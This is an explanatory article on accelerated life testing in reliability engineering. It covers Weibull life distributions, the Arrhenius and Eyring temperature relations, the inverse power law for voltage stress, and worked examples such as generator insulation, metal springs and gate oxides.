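# Accelerated life testing and extrapolating reliability across stress levels

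## Why products are tested at high stress

Engineers use accelerated life testing to estimate how long a product will last without waiting for it to wear out in normal use. They run a sample of units hotter, at a higher voltage or under a heavier load than the product will meet in service, and record when each unit fails. They then use the failure times to calculate how long the product would last under normal conditions. Manufacturers test electronic components, electrical insulation, bearings, adhesives, paints and many other long-lived products this way.

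Manufacturers test products at high stress because they lack the time to test them under normal conditions. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of communications satellites, whose builders may have only eight months to test components that must then work for 10 or 15 years. Eight months under normal conditions would cover between 4 and 7 percent of that life. If the components are reliable, almost none would fail during the test, and the results would only confirm that they last at least eight months.

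According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute NIST, the precision of a reliability estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of failures, so testing more units helps only if more of them fail. A test in which 5 units out of 10 fail is more informative than one in which 2 out of 1,000 fail. Memory chips fail at rates of a few per million per thousand hours. At one per million, a laboratory that ran a thousand chips for a thousand hours, or about six weeks, would expect to see a thousandth of a failure. The more reliable a product is, the harder it is to demonstrate its reliability this way. Raising the stress makes more units fail, but engineers then have to work out what those failures imply about the product under normal use.

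### Terms

In accelerated testing, stress is any condition, such as temperature, voltage, humidity or mechanical load, that engineers raise to make products fail sooner. The use level is the stress a product is under in normal service, and engineers want to estimate reliability at that level. Device-A, an electronic device in Escobar and Meeker's review, has a use level of 10 °C. Some units were tested at that temperature and others at 40, 60 and 80 °C.

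Units of the same design do not all fail at the same moment, so the life of a product is really a spread of lives. The life distribution describes that spread for units under the same conditions. A popular formula for it is the Weibull distribution:

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/α)^β]

Here F(t) is the share of units that have failed by time t, α is the characteristic life (the time by which 63 percent have failed), and β is the shape parameter, which sets how widely the lifetimes vary. NIST gives the example of a car fuel pump with a characteristic life of 8,000 hours and a shape parameter of 1.5. A typical pump runs 800 hours a year, or 4,000 hours in five years. The formula gives F(4,000) = 0.298, so about 30 percent of the pumps will have failed by then.

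The failure rate, or hazard, at a given age is the chance per unit of time that a product still working at that age will fail. For the fuel pumps, the Weibull formula gives about 6 failures per 100,000 running hours at the end of the first year and about 13 at the end of the fifth, an increase that reflects wear. For many products, the failure rate starts high as manufacturing defects show up, falls and stays roughly constant for a long time, then rises as materials wear out.

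Most tests stop before every unit has failed. A unit still working at that point is a censored observation, meaning that its life is known only to exceed the length of the test. Among Device-A units, 14 of 15 failed at 80 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C, and 10 of 100 at 40 °C. None of the 30 units tested at the use temperature of 10 °C failed, so all 30 observations there were censored.

Engineers also distinguish how a thing fails from why. IISE's *Quality Assurance & Reliability*, an engineering glossary, defines a failure mode as the effect by which someone observes the failure, such as a short circuit, and a failure mechanism as the physical, chemical or other process that produces it. One mode can have several mechanisms. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Product Accelerated Testing* (2023), which reproduces the 2013 edition of the international standard on the subject, gives the example of a certain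 type of ceramic capacitor tested at raised voltage. Some units may short because the insulating layer breaks down, and others because gaps in its crystal structure, where oxygen atoms are missing, migrate through it. The two look the same from the outside, so an engineer who does not examine the failed parts will count them as one kind of failure.

The last term is the acceleration factor, which is life at the use level divided by life at the test level. If the median unit lasts 500 hours in the test and the factor is 20, the median unit will last 10,000 hours in use. In the simplest case the same factor holds for every unit, whether it fails early or late, as if the test did nothing except run the clock faster:

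F_use(t) = F_test(t/AF)

If testing speeds up failure by a factor of 20, the share of units that fail within 500 hours of testing equals the share that fail within 10,000 hours of use. The satellite builders would need a factor of 15 for eight months of testing to represent ten years of use, and 22.5 for it to represent fifteen years. To calculate the factor, engineers need a life-stress relation, a formula that links typical life to stress. The two most common are the Arrhenius relation, for temperature, and the inverse power law, for voltage and mechanical load.

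### Ways to make failure come sooner

The gentlest way to speed up a life test is to run the product more often without changing anything else. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a bearing in a washing-machine agitator, which has a median life of 12 years in a household that washes 8 loads a week. A laboratory can run 112 loads a week (16 a day), which is 14 times as many and cuts the median life to about 10 months. Engineers do not have to wait for every bearing to fail, so they may have useful results within weeks.

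This works if the bearing survives the same number of loads (about 5,000) at either pace, as it often does. When researchers raised the frequency of the voltage on electrical insulation from 60 to 412 hertz, its life shortened by a factor of about 6.87, the ratio of the two frequencies. But a toaster that never cools down between slices gets hotter than it would in a kitchen, which may change the number of cycles it survives. The error can also go the other way, since some parts of copying machines last for more pages when the machine prints faster. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* points out that if a washer's owner uses it six hours a week, testers can shorten the test by a factor of 28 by never switching it off. The method doesn't help with a product that already runs all the time, such as a computer server, because there are no idle hours to remove.

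Idle hours may matter too, because a test that covers only working hours leaves out the damage that occurs between uses, even if it doesn't raise the stress. The Bureau of Indian Standards describes a snow plough with a required life of ten years. Its owner uses it for two hours at a time, four times a month, three months a year, which makes 240 working hours. A 300-hour test would cover those, but ten years contain 87,600 hours. The plough spends about 20,000 of them in extreme cold, which makes materials brittle, and about 6,000 in great heat, which ages plastic and paint. Damp also corrodes the frame in the shed, and a corroded frame withstands vibration less well when the plough is used again.

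A second way is to speed up the ageing itself. Heat and humidity accelerate many chemical processes, including the weakening of glued joints and the growth of conducting filaments across insulators, which causes short circuits. Some satellite parts run continuously, so there is no idle time to cut, and faster ageing is one of the few ways to accelerate their tests. Stronger radiation can also speed up ageing. Sunlight degrades PVC over years, but a lamp with more ultraviolet light can deliver the same dose sooner. Escobar and Meeker note that the calculation then resembles the one for running a product more often.

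Engineers can also raise the load relative to the strength of the unit. A unit fails when its strength drops below the load on it. Suppose an insulator can withstand 40 kilovolts when new and slowly weakens. In service at 10 kilovolts, it fails once it has lost three quarters of its strength. In a test at 30 kilovolts, it fails after losing only one quarter, which happens sooner even if it weakens at the same speed. A higher voltage may both speed up chemical degradation and narrow the margin between strength and load. It is then hard to predict from physical theory how life depends on voltage, and a formula that fits the test data may not hold at the use level.

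Sometimes engineers can estimate a product's life without waiting for it to fail. In an accelerated degradation test, they measure how much stiffness a spring has lost or how far a resistor's value has drifted, and predict when it will cross the limit that counts as failure. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Through Testing* (2015), written for the US Department of Defense, recommends this where feasible, because such measurements give more information per unit tested and are more closely related to the underlying failure mechanism. The method requires something measurable that worsens gradually, and some systems show no decline before they fail.

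### Estimating life and finding weaknesses

Engineers run all of these tests to get a number, but they also raise stress for a quite different purpose. The two are easy to confuse because both are called accelerated testing. IEC's *Methods for product accelerated testing* (2023), the current edition of the international standard, distinguishes quantitative tests, which estimate how many failures to expect after a given time in use, from qualitative tests, which look for faults that could eventually cause failures in the field, so that the designers can remove them.

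The best-known qualitative test is HALT (highly accelerated life testing). Engineers put a few prototypes in a chamber and step up the heat, cold, vibration and speed of temperature changes until something breaks. They find out why, strengthen the weak part and continue until the next part fails. The test typically takes three days. The stress goes far beyond the specification, partly because mass-produced units are often weaker than prototypes, which are built with care and with managers watching. A design whose prototypes only just pass at the specified stress may therefore fail in customers' hands.

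HALT does not estimate how long a product will last, although people usually expand the name as "highly accelerated life test". The Bureau of Indian Standards calls that name an error and says the L stands for "limit", because the test shows how much stress a design can bear. The National Research Council keeps the old name but agrees that HALT is unsuitable for assessing reliability, because the test is too short and the stress too extreme. Engineers also change the design after each failure, so the data come from versions of the product that have since been replaced.

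The Bureau of Indian Standards and the National Research Council differ more on what kind of failure HALT produces. The Bureau says the test aims to provoke failures that are likely to happen in the field eventually, while the Council describes it as inducing failures that are unlikely under normal conditions. Both descriptions can be true of the same test, because extreme stress exposes real weaknesses and also breaks things that would never have broken in use. Someone therefore has to judge which kind each failure is. Escobar and Meeker recount a case from the statistician Wayne Nelson in which a costly effort went into removing a failure that would never have occurred in use.

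Such a mistake in a qualitative test wastes money and leaves the product a little sturdier than necessary, but in a quantitative test it makes the life estimate wrong without any visible sign of the error.

### The same mechanism in the test and in use

Calculating a product's life in normal use from a high-stress test assumes that the same mechanism causes failure in both. NIST includes this assumption in its definition of physical acceleration, under which high stress produces the same failures as normal stress, only much sooner. If a contact corrodes through in ten years of service, it must corrode through by the same chemistry in the test for an acceleration factor to convert test time into service time. If the solder melts in the test instead, the time to melting is unrelated to how long corrosion will take, so multiplying it by an acceleration factor gives a meaningless result.

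Escobar and Meeker's guidelines begin with the requirement that a test produce the same failure mode as seen in the field. Taken literally, this is too weak. The ceramic capacitors that short in the test and those that short in service share a failure mode, but may have failed by different mechanisms. Voltage may not speed up both mechanisms equally, and NIST considers it unlikely that one acceleration factor will fit both. It advises sorting the failures by type first and analysing each type separately. A unit that fails by one mechanism after 300 hours then counts as a censored observation for the other, because it lasted 300 hours without failing that way.

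Accelerated life testing is much easier for a single part than for a whole machine. The National Research Council finds these tests most useful when one failure mode predominates and depends on one kind of stress, so engineers mostly apply them to components.

The assumption can fail in two ways. A test may trigger a high-stress-only mechanism, one that would not occur in use, like the melting solder. It may also miss a masked mechanism, one that matters in use but does not appear in the test because another causes failure first.

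The assumption is difficult to check directly because the check has to be made at or near the use level. Hardly anything fails there, as with the thirty Device-A units at 10 °C, which is why the engineers raised the stress in the first place. Support for the assumption has to come from knowledge of the physics and chemistry of the failure or from long experience with similar products. Often there is not enough of either, and the test goes ahead because nobody has a better idea. Escobar and Meeker agree with the reliability engineer R. A. Evans, who objected in 1977 that being "the only game in town" does not justify an accelerated test.

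## How temperature shortens life: the Arrhenius relation

Engineers use the Arrhenius relation to convert life in a hot test into life at normal temperature. It began as a formula for how the speed of a chemical reaction depends on temperature. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius used it in 1889 to study how acid breaks down cane sugar. Ruoff (2026), in *What Rate Theories Compute*, traces the equation behind it to the Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff, who obtained it in 1884.

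### The rate formula

R = A exp(−Ea/kT)

R is the reaction rate, and T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). Ea is the activation energy, which sets how strongly the rate depends on temperature. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy and equals 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin, or 1/11,605. A is a constant that depends on the material and process but not on temperature.

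In a single-step reaction, the activation energy is roughly the minimum energy molecules need to react. Molecules share heat unevenly, and very few have that much energy at any moment. To a first approximation, exp(−Ea/kT) is the fraction that do, and A is the rate at which the reaction would run if all of them did. With an activation energy of 0.5 eV, the fraction is about 16 in a billion at 50 °C and about 390 in a billion at 120 °C. The reaction therefore runs 24.5 times as fast at 120 °C, although the absolute temperature is only 22 percent higher (393 kelvin rather than 323).

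Few products fail through a single-step reaction. A glued joint, for instance, may weaken through a chain of reactions, each with its own A and Ea. The formula can still hold if one step, called the rate-limiting step, is much slower than the others. That step determines the speed of the whole chain, so heat speeds up both by the same factor. Escobar and Meeker consider this a strong assumption that engineers can rarely verify completely.

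NIST reports that the relation has worked well for failure mechanisms that depend on chemical reactions, diffusion or the migration of atoms, a group that includes many of the non-mechanical ways electronics fail. These mechanisms typically have activation energies between about 0.3 and 1.5 eV.

### From reaction rate to life

If a unit fails once a fixed amount of damage has built up, doubling the rate of damage halves the life. Life is then proportional to 1/R, which turns the minus sign in the exponent into a plus:

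L = C exp(Ea/kT)

L is a typical life, such as the median, and C is another constant. In the acceleration factor, which is L at the use temperature divided by L at the test temperature, C cancels. Writing 11,605 for 1/k leaves

AF = exp[Ea(11605/T_use − 11605/T_test)]

The activation energy is the only unknown in this formula. ReliaSoft's *Arrhenius Relationship* notes that if engineers take its value from a handbook instead of measuring it, that assumption alone determines the acceleration factor.

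To measure it, they test at two or more temperatures and use the logarithm of the life formula:

ln L = ln C + Ea × (11605/T)

This is the equation of a straight line. If an engineer plots the logarithm of life against 11605/T, the points should fall on a line with slope Ea. If the engineer uses 1/T instead, the slope is Ea/k. Such a graph is called an Arrhenius plot. Its horizontal axis usually shows ordinary temperatures, spaced according to their reciprocals, so that engineers can extend the line to the use temperature and read off the life there.

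Escobar and Meeker consider an adhesive-bonded power element, an electronic part meant for use at 50 °C, which engineers propose to test at 120 °C. The two temperatures are 323.15 and 393.15 kelvin, so the difference in the brackets is 35.91 − 29.52, or 6.39. Experience with the product suggests an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. The acceleration factor is 12.9 at 0.4 eV, 24.5 at 0.5 eV and 46.4 at 0.6 eV. If the median unit lasted 1,000 hours in the test, it would last about a year and a half of continuous use at 50 °C if the activation energy were 0.4 eV, and more than five years if it were 0.6 eV.

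Because the activation energy is in the exponent, an error in it multiplies the estimated life. For the power element, each extra 0.1 eV multiplies the estimate by 1.9. The effect grows with the difference between the two temperatures. NIST calculates that going from 125 °C down to 25 °C multiplies life by 133 at 0.5 eV and by 17,597 at 1.0 eV, since doubling the activation energy squares the factor.

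Measuring the activation energy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose engineers test the power element at 100 and 120 °C and extend the line to 50 °C. On the reciprocal temperature scale, the distance from 120 to 50 °C is four times the distance between the two test temperatures. If the units at 100 °C happen to last 10 percent longer than is typical, the measured activation energy will be 0.06 eV too high and the estimated life at 50 °C will be 47 percent too long.

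Some published warnings give a larger effect than this. Electronics Cooling's *We Still Have a Headache with Arrhenius* (2001) reports that a 0.1 eV error at 60 °C changes the calculated life by a factor of more than 30. That is correct when life is calculated directly from L = C exp(Ea/kT) with a fixed value of C. In an accelerated test, the observed failures establish life at the test temperature, so an error in Ea affects only the extrapolation from there to the use temperature.

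### The Eyring relation

Arrhenius's relation was a description of what chemists had observed. The American chemist Henry Eyring later derived a similar formula from physical theory, with an additional power of temperature in front:

R = A Tᵐ exp(−Ea/kT)

The Eyring relation multiplies the Arrhenius acceleration factor by (T_test/T_use)ᵐ, with temperatures in kelvin. Published applications use a fixed m between 0 and 1, and m = 0 gives the Arrhenius relation. Escobar and Meeker calculate the factor for a failure in the metal wiring of an electronic device that normally runs at 90 °C and will be tested at 160 °C. With an activation energy of about 1.2 eV, the Arrhenius factor is 491. With m = 1, the extra term is 1.19 and the Eyring factor is 586.

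The 19 percent gap arises only if both formulas use the same activation energy. Engineers who fit the activation energy to test data will get a different value from each formula. Ruoff shows that the slope of an Arrhenius plot equals the Eyring energy plus a small amount, which for m = 1 is kT, or 0.037 eV at 160 °C. If failures at around 160 °C give 1.2 eV under the Arrhenius relation, they give about 1.163 eV under Eyring's, and the Eyring factor drops from 586 to about 483, which is less than 2 percent below the Arrhenius figure.

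Escobar and Meeker also found numerically that when the activation energy is estimated from the data, a positive m gives a somewhat smaller factor and so a more cautious estimate. Determining m from data would take an extremely large data set, so engineers often drop the term. The Eyring relation is more useful for adding a second stress, such as voltage, although the general version then has five constants to estimate.

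### "Ten degrees halves life"

Under a popular rule of thumb that omits the activation energy, every 10 °C rise in temperature halves the life of electronics. According to the trade magazine Electronics Cooling (2017), the rule comes from the Arrhenius relation with an activation energy of about 0.8 eV and temperatures between roughly 75 and 125 °C. Even under those conditions it is approximate, since at 0.8 eV a 10 °C rise shortens life by a factor of 2.1 starting from 75 °C and 1.8 starting from 125 °C.

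Setting the acceleration factor to 2 and solving for Ea gives the activation energy at which the rule is exactly true:

| Rise in temperature | Activation energy at which life halves |
|---|---|
| 25 to 35 °C | 0.55 eV |
| 50 to 60 °C | 0.64 eV |
| 75 to 85 °C | 0.74 eV |
| 100 to 110 °C | 0.85 eV |
| 125 to 135 °C | 0.97 eV |

The required energy goes up because ten degrees makes less difference to 1/T when T is already high.

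The rule is rarely far off over a single 10-degree step, but its errors compound over a long extrapolation. The power element is tested 70 degrees above its use level, so the rule gives seven halvings, or a factor of 128. The Arrhenius relation gives a factor of between 12.9 and 46.4, so an engineer who relied on the rule would overestimate the life by a factor of about 3 to 10.

The ten-degree rule seems to have been imprecise from the beginning. The earliest version that the 2017 article's author had seen appeared in a 1968 proposal from the manufacturer Collins Radio, alongside newer results in which life halved with every 15 °C rise. The article also describes a study in which heat pipes (sealed tubes that carry heat away from electronics) degraded in line with the Arrhenius relation. The study's author concluded from this that they followed the rule, and the resulting guideline spread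 through several publications. The original data were sufficient to calculate the activation energy, which differed significantly from the one the rule implies.

Even a correct activation energy can give an irrelevant answer. The same article considers a memory device with a measured activation energy of 1.13 eV, which could run for ten years at 85 °C. By the Arrhenius relation, it would last about 1,000 years at 45 °C and about 280 years at 55 °C, but something else would presumably break first at either temperature. (The article gives 3,800 and 1,000 years for these temperatures, but those figures fit 35 and 45 °C.)

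### Quasi-activation energy

Escobar and Meeker think it is more accurate to call Ea a quasi-activation energy for most real products. Engineers obtain it from the slope of a line through failure times, and it may not be the energy barrier of any particular reaction.

An Arrhenius plot can be straight even when its slope doesn't match the activation energy of any single reaction step. *Examination of the concept of degree of rate control* (2008) describes a computer simulation of a reaction network in which the researchers knew the activation energy of every step. Over a range of temperatures, the overall rate gave a straight Arrhenius plot with an apparent activation energy of 2.85 eV, but no step had an activation energy close to that. This value was a kind of average over several steps, weighted by how much each one controlled the overall rate. Ruoff points out that quite different mechanisms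 can produce the same straight line, and that even for a simple reaction the slope measures a difference between average energies, which can change with temperature.

If one slow step controls the process at every temperature of interest, there is a physical reason to expect the line to continue below the tested range. If the slope is an average over several steps, their weights may shift as the product gets cooler, changing the slope. The test data can look straight in both cases.

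Engineers have long used the Arrhenius relation with satisfactory results, and in some fields they trust it more than a single experiment. Escobar and Meeker cite Wayne Nelson's remark that when data on motor insulation do not fit the relation, the data are suspect. Such confidence rests on long experience with one type of product and does not transfer to a new one.

### One activation energy for a whole device

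For decades, engineers commonly assigned an electronic device a single activation energy, even though it can fail by many mechanisms. MIL-HDBK-217, the US military's handbook for predicting the reliability of electronics, first published in 1965, helped establish this practice. Most of its models for microelectronics multiplied a base failure rate by factors for quality, voltage and temperature, and the temperature factor was an Arrhenius-type exponential.

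Pecht (1993), in *The Influence of Temperature on Microelectronic Device Failure Mechanisms*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, called this practice inappropriate and misleading. The mechanisms inside one device respond differently to heat, with acceleration factors from 6.5 to 503, and the dominant mechanism can change when the manufacturing process does. Some mechanisms slow down as the temperature rises. For example, energetic "hot" electrons, which gradually alter the voltage at which a transistor switches, do more damage in the cold, and Pecht lists an activation energy of −0.06 eV for them. A designer who assumes 0.7 eV for a device that fails this way, and cools it to extend its life, will make it fail sooner.

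*Details of Reliability Calculations*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, still assumes an activation energy of 0.7 eV to convert 1,000-hour tests at 125 °C into life at 55 °C, which gives an acceleration factor of 77. For a mechanism at −0.06 eV, the true factor between those temperatures would be about 0.7. The device would fail sooner in use than in the test, and its estimated life would be more than a hundred times too long.

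The Arrhenius relation is usually said to have been meant for only one failure mechanism at a time. NIST's advice to analyse each type of failure separately is consistent with this reading. *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (2016), from the microelectronics standards body JEDEC, also lists activation energies by mechanism. Engineers use these to estimate each mechanism's failure rate at the use level, then add the rates. They cannot use one average activation energy instead, because the combined rate of two mechanisms with different activation energies does not form a straight line on an Arrhenius plot.

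This answers the objection to a single activation energy, but Pecht raised others. One is that published values disagree even for the same mechanism. In electromigration, an electric current gradually pushes metal atoms along a chip's wiring until a gap opens. Pecht's table lists values for it from 0.24 to 2.56 eV. Part of the spread comes from differences in the metal. One source gives 0.5 eV for fine-grained aluminium, and others give 1.0 eV for coarse-grained aluminium with a glass coating. An engineer who looks up "electromigration" without matching the material could therefore be wrong by several tenths of an electronvolt. Pecht warns that an error of 0.1 eV can change the estimated time between failures tenfold. That is about right across the whole operating range he considers, from 125 down to −55 °C, where the Arrhenius formula gives a factor of 11. Over the 70 degrees of the power-element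 test, the same error gave a factor of only 1.9.

Pecht also argued that a single mechanism may have no constant activation energy, and gave electromigration as an example. *Solute-Aware Stochastic Korhonen Model of Electromigration in Wide vs Near-Bamboo Al-Cu Lines* (Dingari and Heskett, 2026) supports him with simulations of aluminium wiring that contains a little copper, which manufacturers add because it slows the movement of the aluminium. In the model, only dissolved copper can drift away, and more of it dissolves as the wire gets hotter, so the wire's behaviour changes gradually with temperature although the failure mechanism stays the same. Dingari and Heskett fitted the standard formula to simulated results between 250 and 300 °C and extended it to 150 °C, where it predicted a median time to the first gap up to 2.33 times the simulated value. This result is simulated, not measured,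 but it shows how an extrapolation can be wrong by that much even when failures are sorted by mechanism.

Shelf-life studies have run into a similar difficulty. *Bayesian modeling of predictive stability under generalized Arrhenius non-linear kinetics* (2026) compared several ways to predict slow degradation at low temperatures from faster degradation at high ones. Only a model that allowed for departures from the Arrhenius line gave consistently stable predictions.

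For some mechanisms the relation is simply the wrong formula. Solder joints crack because the parts they connect expand and contract by different amounts as equipment warms up and cools down. The damage depends on the size and number of the temperature swings, and a steady temperature says little about either. Electronics Cooling's *Rethinking Thermal Design Priorities in Electronics Packaging* (2026) cites tests in which swings of 80 °C, all within the permitted operating temperature, cut the average life by a factor of up to 3.7 when the solder was poorly chosen. (The article promotes a particular cooling material, but the point about solder is a standard one.)

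When the US Air Force's F-15E supplied its electronics with air 15 °C cooler than the F-15D had, the average time between failures improved by at least as much as MIL-HDBK-217 predicted, according to a 1994 conference paper that the 2017 Electronics Cooling article describes. But the US Army had lost confidence in the method, and in 1996 it barred the handbook and similar documents from its requests for proposals because they could produce misleading predictions.

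No single method has replaced it. In June 2026 the engineering association IEEE published a revised standard for predicting the reliability of electronic hardware. According to *Publication of IEEE Std 1413-2026*, an announcement from CALCE, the research centre that Pecht founded, anyone making a prediction must state the data, assumptions, methods and uncertainties behind it. The standard leaves the choice of method open, so an engineer may still assume 0.7 eV for a whole device but has to tell the customer.

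## How voltage and load shorten life: the inverse power law

Heat is only one of the stresses that engineers raise. For voltage, pressure and mechanical load, they usually convert life in the test into life in use with the inverse power law:

L = C/Vⁿ

L is a typical life, such as the median, and V is the voltage or other stress. Engineers estimate the constants C and n from test data. They also apply the law to humidity and rate of use, according to *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data* (2026).

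The exponent n sets how strongly stress shortens life. If n is 0, stress has no effect. If n is 1, doubling the stress halves the life. For example, a washing-machine bearing that lasts for the same number of washes at any pace wears out in half the time if the machine runs twice as often. Electrical insulation can have a much higher exponent. At n = 9, doubling the voltage divides the life by 512.

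Taking logarithms turns the law into the equation of a straight line:

ln L = ln C − n ln V

If an engineer plots life against voltage with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points should fall on a line that slopes down with a gradient of n. ReliaSoft's *Inverse Power Law Relationship* notes that estimating the two constants is then as simple as reading off the slope and the intercept. In the acceleration factor C cancels, as it does in the Arrhenius relation:

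AF = (V_test/V_use)ⁿ

Suppose a component runs at 100 volts in service, and the median unit lasts 100 hours in a test at 200 volts. If n is 8, the acceleration factor is 2⁸, or 256, and the median life in service is 25,600 hours, just under three years. If n is 10, the factor is 1,024 and the median life is nearly 12 years. Testing at 150 volts would make the estimate less sensitive to n, because the two factors would be 26 and 58, a ratio of a little over 2 instead of 4. But the median unit would then last between 1,000 and 1,800 hours in the test instead of 100.

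### Insulation that weakens with age

Escobar and Meeker derive the law from the picture of insulation that weakens with age until its strength has fallen to the applied voltage. Suppose that the strength S declines as a power of time:

S(t) = S₁ t^(−1/n)

S₁ is the strength after one unit of time, such as an hour. (At time zero the formula gives infinite strength, so it cannot describe brand-new insulation.) The unit fails at the age L at which S(L) = V. Solving S₁ L^(−1/n) = V for L gives

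L = (S₁/V)ⁿ

This is the inverse power law, with C equal to S₁ⁿ.

A small change in voltage can greatly change how long insulation lasts because it weakens slowly with age. At n = 9, insulation loses only about 23 percent of its strength each time its age increases tenfold, so lowering the voltage by the same percentage makes it last ten times as long.

Some units start out stronger than others. At n = 9, a unit whose S₁ is 10 percent higher lasts about 2.4 times as long at every voltage. The lives of individual units can therefore vary widely while a single acceleration factor holds for all.

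Higher voltage may also make the insulation weaken faster. If the rate of ageing is proportional to Vᵐ, life is still an inverse power of voltage, but the exponent becomes n + m. A life test measures only this sum, so engineers cannot tell how much of the effect comes from faster ageing and how much from the narrower margin between strength and voltage.

This derivation does not explain why strength should decline as a power of time. Escobar and Meeker say that it is not based on an understanding of what happens to the material at the molecular level. The inverse power law is mainly empirical, and engineers use it because it has often described their test data well.

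Gleaton, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Current Overview of Statistical Fiber Bundles Model*, give a more detailed model of thin insulating films. They treat a film as many cells side by side, each a stack of tiny capacitors that share the voltage equally. When one capacitor breaks down, it starts to conduct, and the others in its stack take on its share. In a stack of five under 10 volts, the load on each remaining capacitor rises from 2 volts to 2.5 after the first breakdown and to 3.3 after the second. The film fails as soon as any one stack does, and with very many stacks the lives of such films follow a Weibull distribution. This accounts for the spread of lives, but calculating how life depends on voltage also requires knowing how quickly a single capacitor breaks down under a given load.

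### The generator insulation test

Escobar and Meeker apply the power law to a new mica-based insulation for the conducting bars in generators. As an organic binder in the insulation degrades, the material can withstand less voltage. The design called for 120 volts per millimetre of thickness. Engineers tested 15 samples at each of five higher levels and stopped after 6,480 hours, or about nine months.

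| Volts per millimetre | Failed | Still working at 6,480 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 0 | 15 |
| 190 | 3 | 12 |
| 200 | 7 | 8 |
| 210 | 11 | 4 |
| 220 | 15 | 0 |

The two highest levels are enough for a rough estimate of n. The median sample (the eighth of 15 to fail) lasted 3,019 hours at 220 volts per millimetre and 4,902 hours at 210. Lowering the voltage by 4.5 percent made life 1.62 times as long, which gives an exponent of about 10.4. Escobar and Meeker's estimate from the whole data set is about 9. The 15 censored observations at 170 also affect that estimate, because some of those samples would probably have failed if the exponent were much smaller.

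With n = 9, life at the use level of 120 volts per millimetre is 23 times as long as at 170. Escobar and Meeker also give factors of 11 for n = 7 and 46 for n = 11. But nothing failed at 170, so the failure times have to come from higher levels, and extrapolating from those is more uncertain. From 220 down to 120, the factor is 70 for n = 7, 234 for n = 9 and 786 for n = 11.

The engineers wanted to know when 1 percent and 5 percent of the insulation would have failed in service, so the early failures matter most. The first sample to fail at 220 lasted 401 hours. At the use level it would have lasted about 3 years if n were 7, 11 years if n were 9 and 36 years if n were 11.

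### Other formulas for the same data

So far we have assumed that the power law is correct and that only n is uncertain. McGrath and Burke (2025), in *A General Simulation-Based Optimisation Framework for Multipoint Constant-Stress Accelerated Life Tests*, show that in many common life-stress relations, the logarithm of life is linear in some function of the stress. The relations differ only in that function. The power law uses the logarithm of the stress, while others use the stress itself or its square root.

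Statisticians can move smoothly between these choices with the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces the stress V by

(V^λ − 1)/λ

and by ln V when λ is 0. The power law corresponds to λ = 0. At λ = 1, the logarithm of life falls in a straight line with the stress itself, so life is an exponential function of stress.

The generator insulation shows how much depends on λ. In the table below, the constants of each formula are chosen so that all four have the same slope at 205 volts per millimetre, the middle of the range in which samples failed. The power law has n = 9.

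| λ | Logarithm of life is linear in | Life at 190 relative to 220 | Life at 120 relative to 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V | 3.73 | 81 |
| ½ | √V | 3.74 | 131 |
| 0 | ln V (power law) | 3.74 | 234 |
| −1 | 1/V | 3.76 | 1,084 |

The formulas differ by a factor of 13 at the use level, but between 190 and 220 they differ by less than 1 percent, which is far too little to detect with 15 samples at each level.

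Escobar and Meeker report a real case of this kind, a fatigue test of metal springs. Engineers varied the stroke (how far each cycle compressed the spring), the temperature at which they processed the metal, and the manufacturing method (old or new). They stopped the test at 5 million cycles. By then, all the springs had failed at five of the twelve combinations of these settings, and none had failed at one.

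The engineers wanted the 0.10 quantile, the number of cycles by which 10 percent of springs would fail, for the new method at a stroke of 20 thousandths of an inch. With λ = 0 for the stroke the estimate was 900 million cycles, and with λ = 1 it was 84 million. The target was 500 million, so the choice of formula decides whether the estimate is above or below it. (Escobar and Meeker write that the springs would miss the target even with λ = 0. That does not fit an estimate of 900 million, unless they had its lower confidence limit in mind.)

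The data fitted best with λ close to 0. Values near 1 were less plausible, but the data alone could not exclude them because the test had run for only a hundredth of the target life. The engineers were persuaded, from seeing the same kind of failure in similar materials, that λ was near 0 and almost certainly below 1. Escobar and Meeker suggest that a cautious designer could assume λ = 1 anyway.

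### The dispute over thin oxides

Semiconductor engineers have long disagreed about the same choice for gate oxides. A gate oxide is a very thin insulating film, usually of silicon dioxide, between a transistor's control electrode and the channel that carries the current. Under a steady voltage, the film gradually accumulates defects until they form a conducting path and the transistor fails. The stress is the electric field E, the voltage divided by the film's thickness, in megavolts per centimetre (MV/cm).

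*Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of reliable chip design, lists four models, each with its own account of the damage. They correspond to the four rows of the table above:

- In the E model (λ = 1), the field itself strains chemical bonds in the oxide until heat breaks them.
- The root-E model (λ = ½) attributes the damage to current flowing through the film.
- In the power-law model (λ = 0), which uses voltage instead of field, passing electrons excite the bonds between silicon and hydrogen at the edge of the film and release the hydrogen.
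- In the 1/E model (λ = −1), electrons that cross the film produce "holes", which behave like positive charges, travel back into the oxide and damage it.

The power law has a proposed molecular mechanism in this one application. Suehle, in *Ultra-Thin Gate Oxide Reliability*, reviews evidence that in the thinnest films the damage comes from energetic electrons and depends on the voltage. This supports using voltage as the stress, but does not by itself establish that life follows a power law in voltage.

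For thicker films the argument has mostly been between E and 1/E. Blish and Durrant (2000), in *Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models*, a report for the chip makers' consortium SEMATECH, give both formulas with typical constants. At a fixed temperature they are

E model: L = A exp(−γE)

1/E model: L = B exp(G/E)

Blish and Durrant put γ at about 3 per MV/cm and G at about 350 MV/cm. With these values, reducing the field from 8 MV/cm in a test to 4 MV/cm in use multiplies life by about 160,000 under the E model and about 10¹⁹ under the 1/E model. An oxide that lasted one hour in the test would last about 19 years in use under the E model and about a million billion years under the 1/E model. Part of this gap comes from the constants, which make the 1/E curve steeper at 8 MV/cm. Reducing G to 192 MV/cm gives both curves the same slope there, but the 1/E factor is still 26 billion.

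Blish and Durrant favour the E model for silicon dioxide thicker than about 4 nanometres. They cite several long tests in which it fitted the results better at low fields, the condition in which customers' devices operate. They did not know how accurate either model would be for thinner films.

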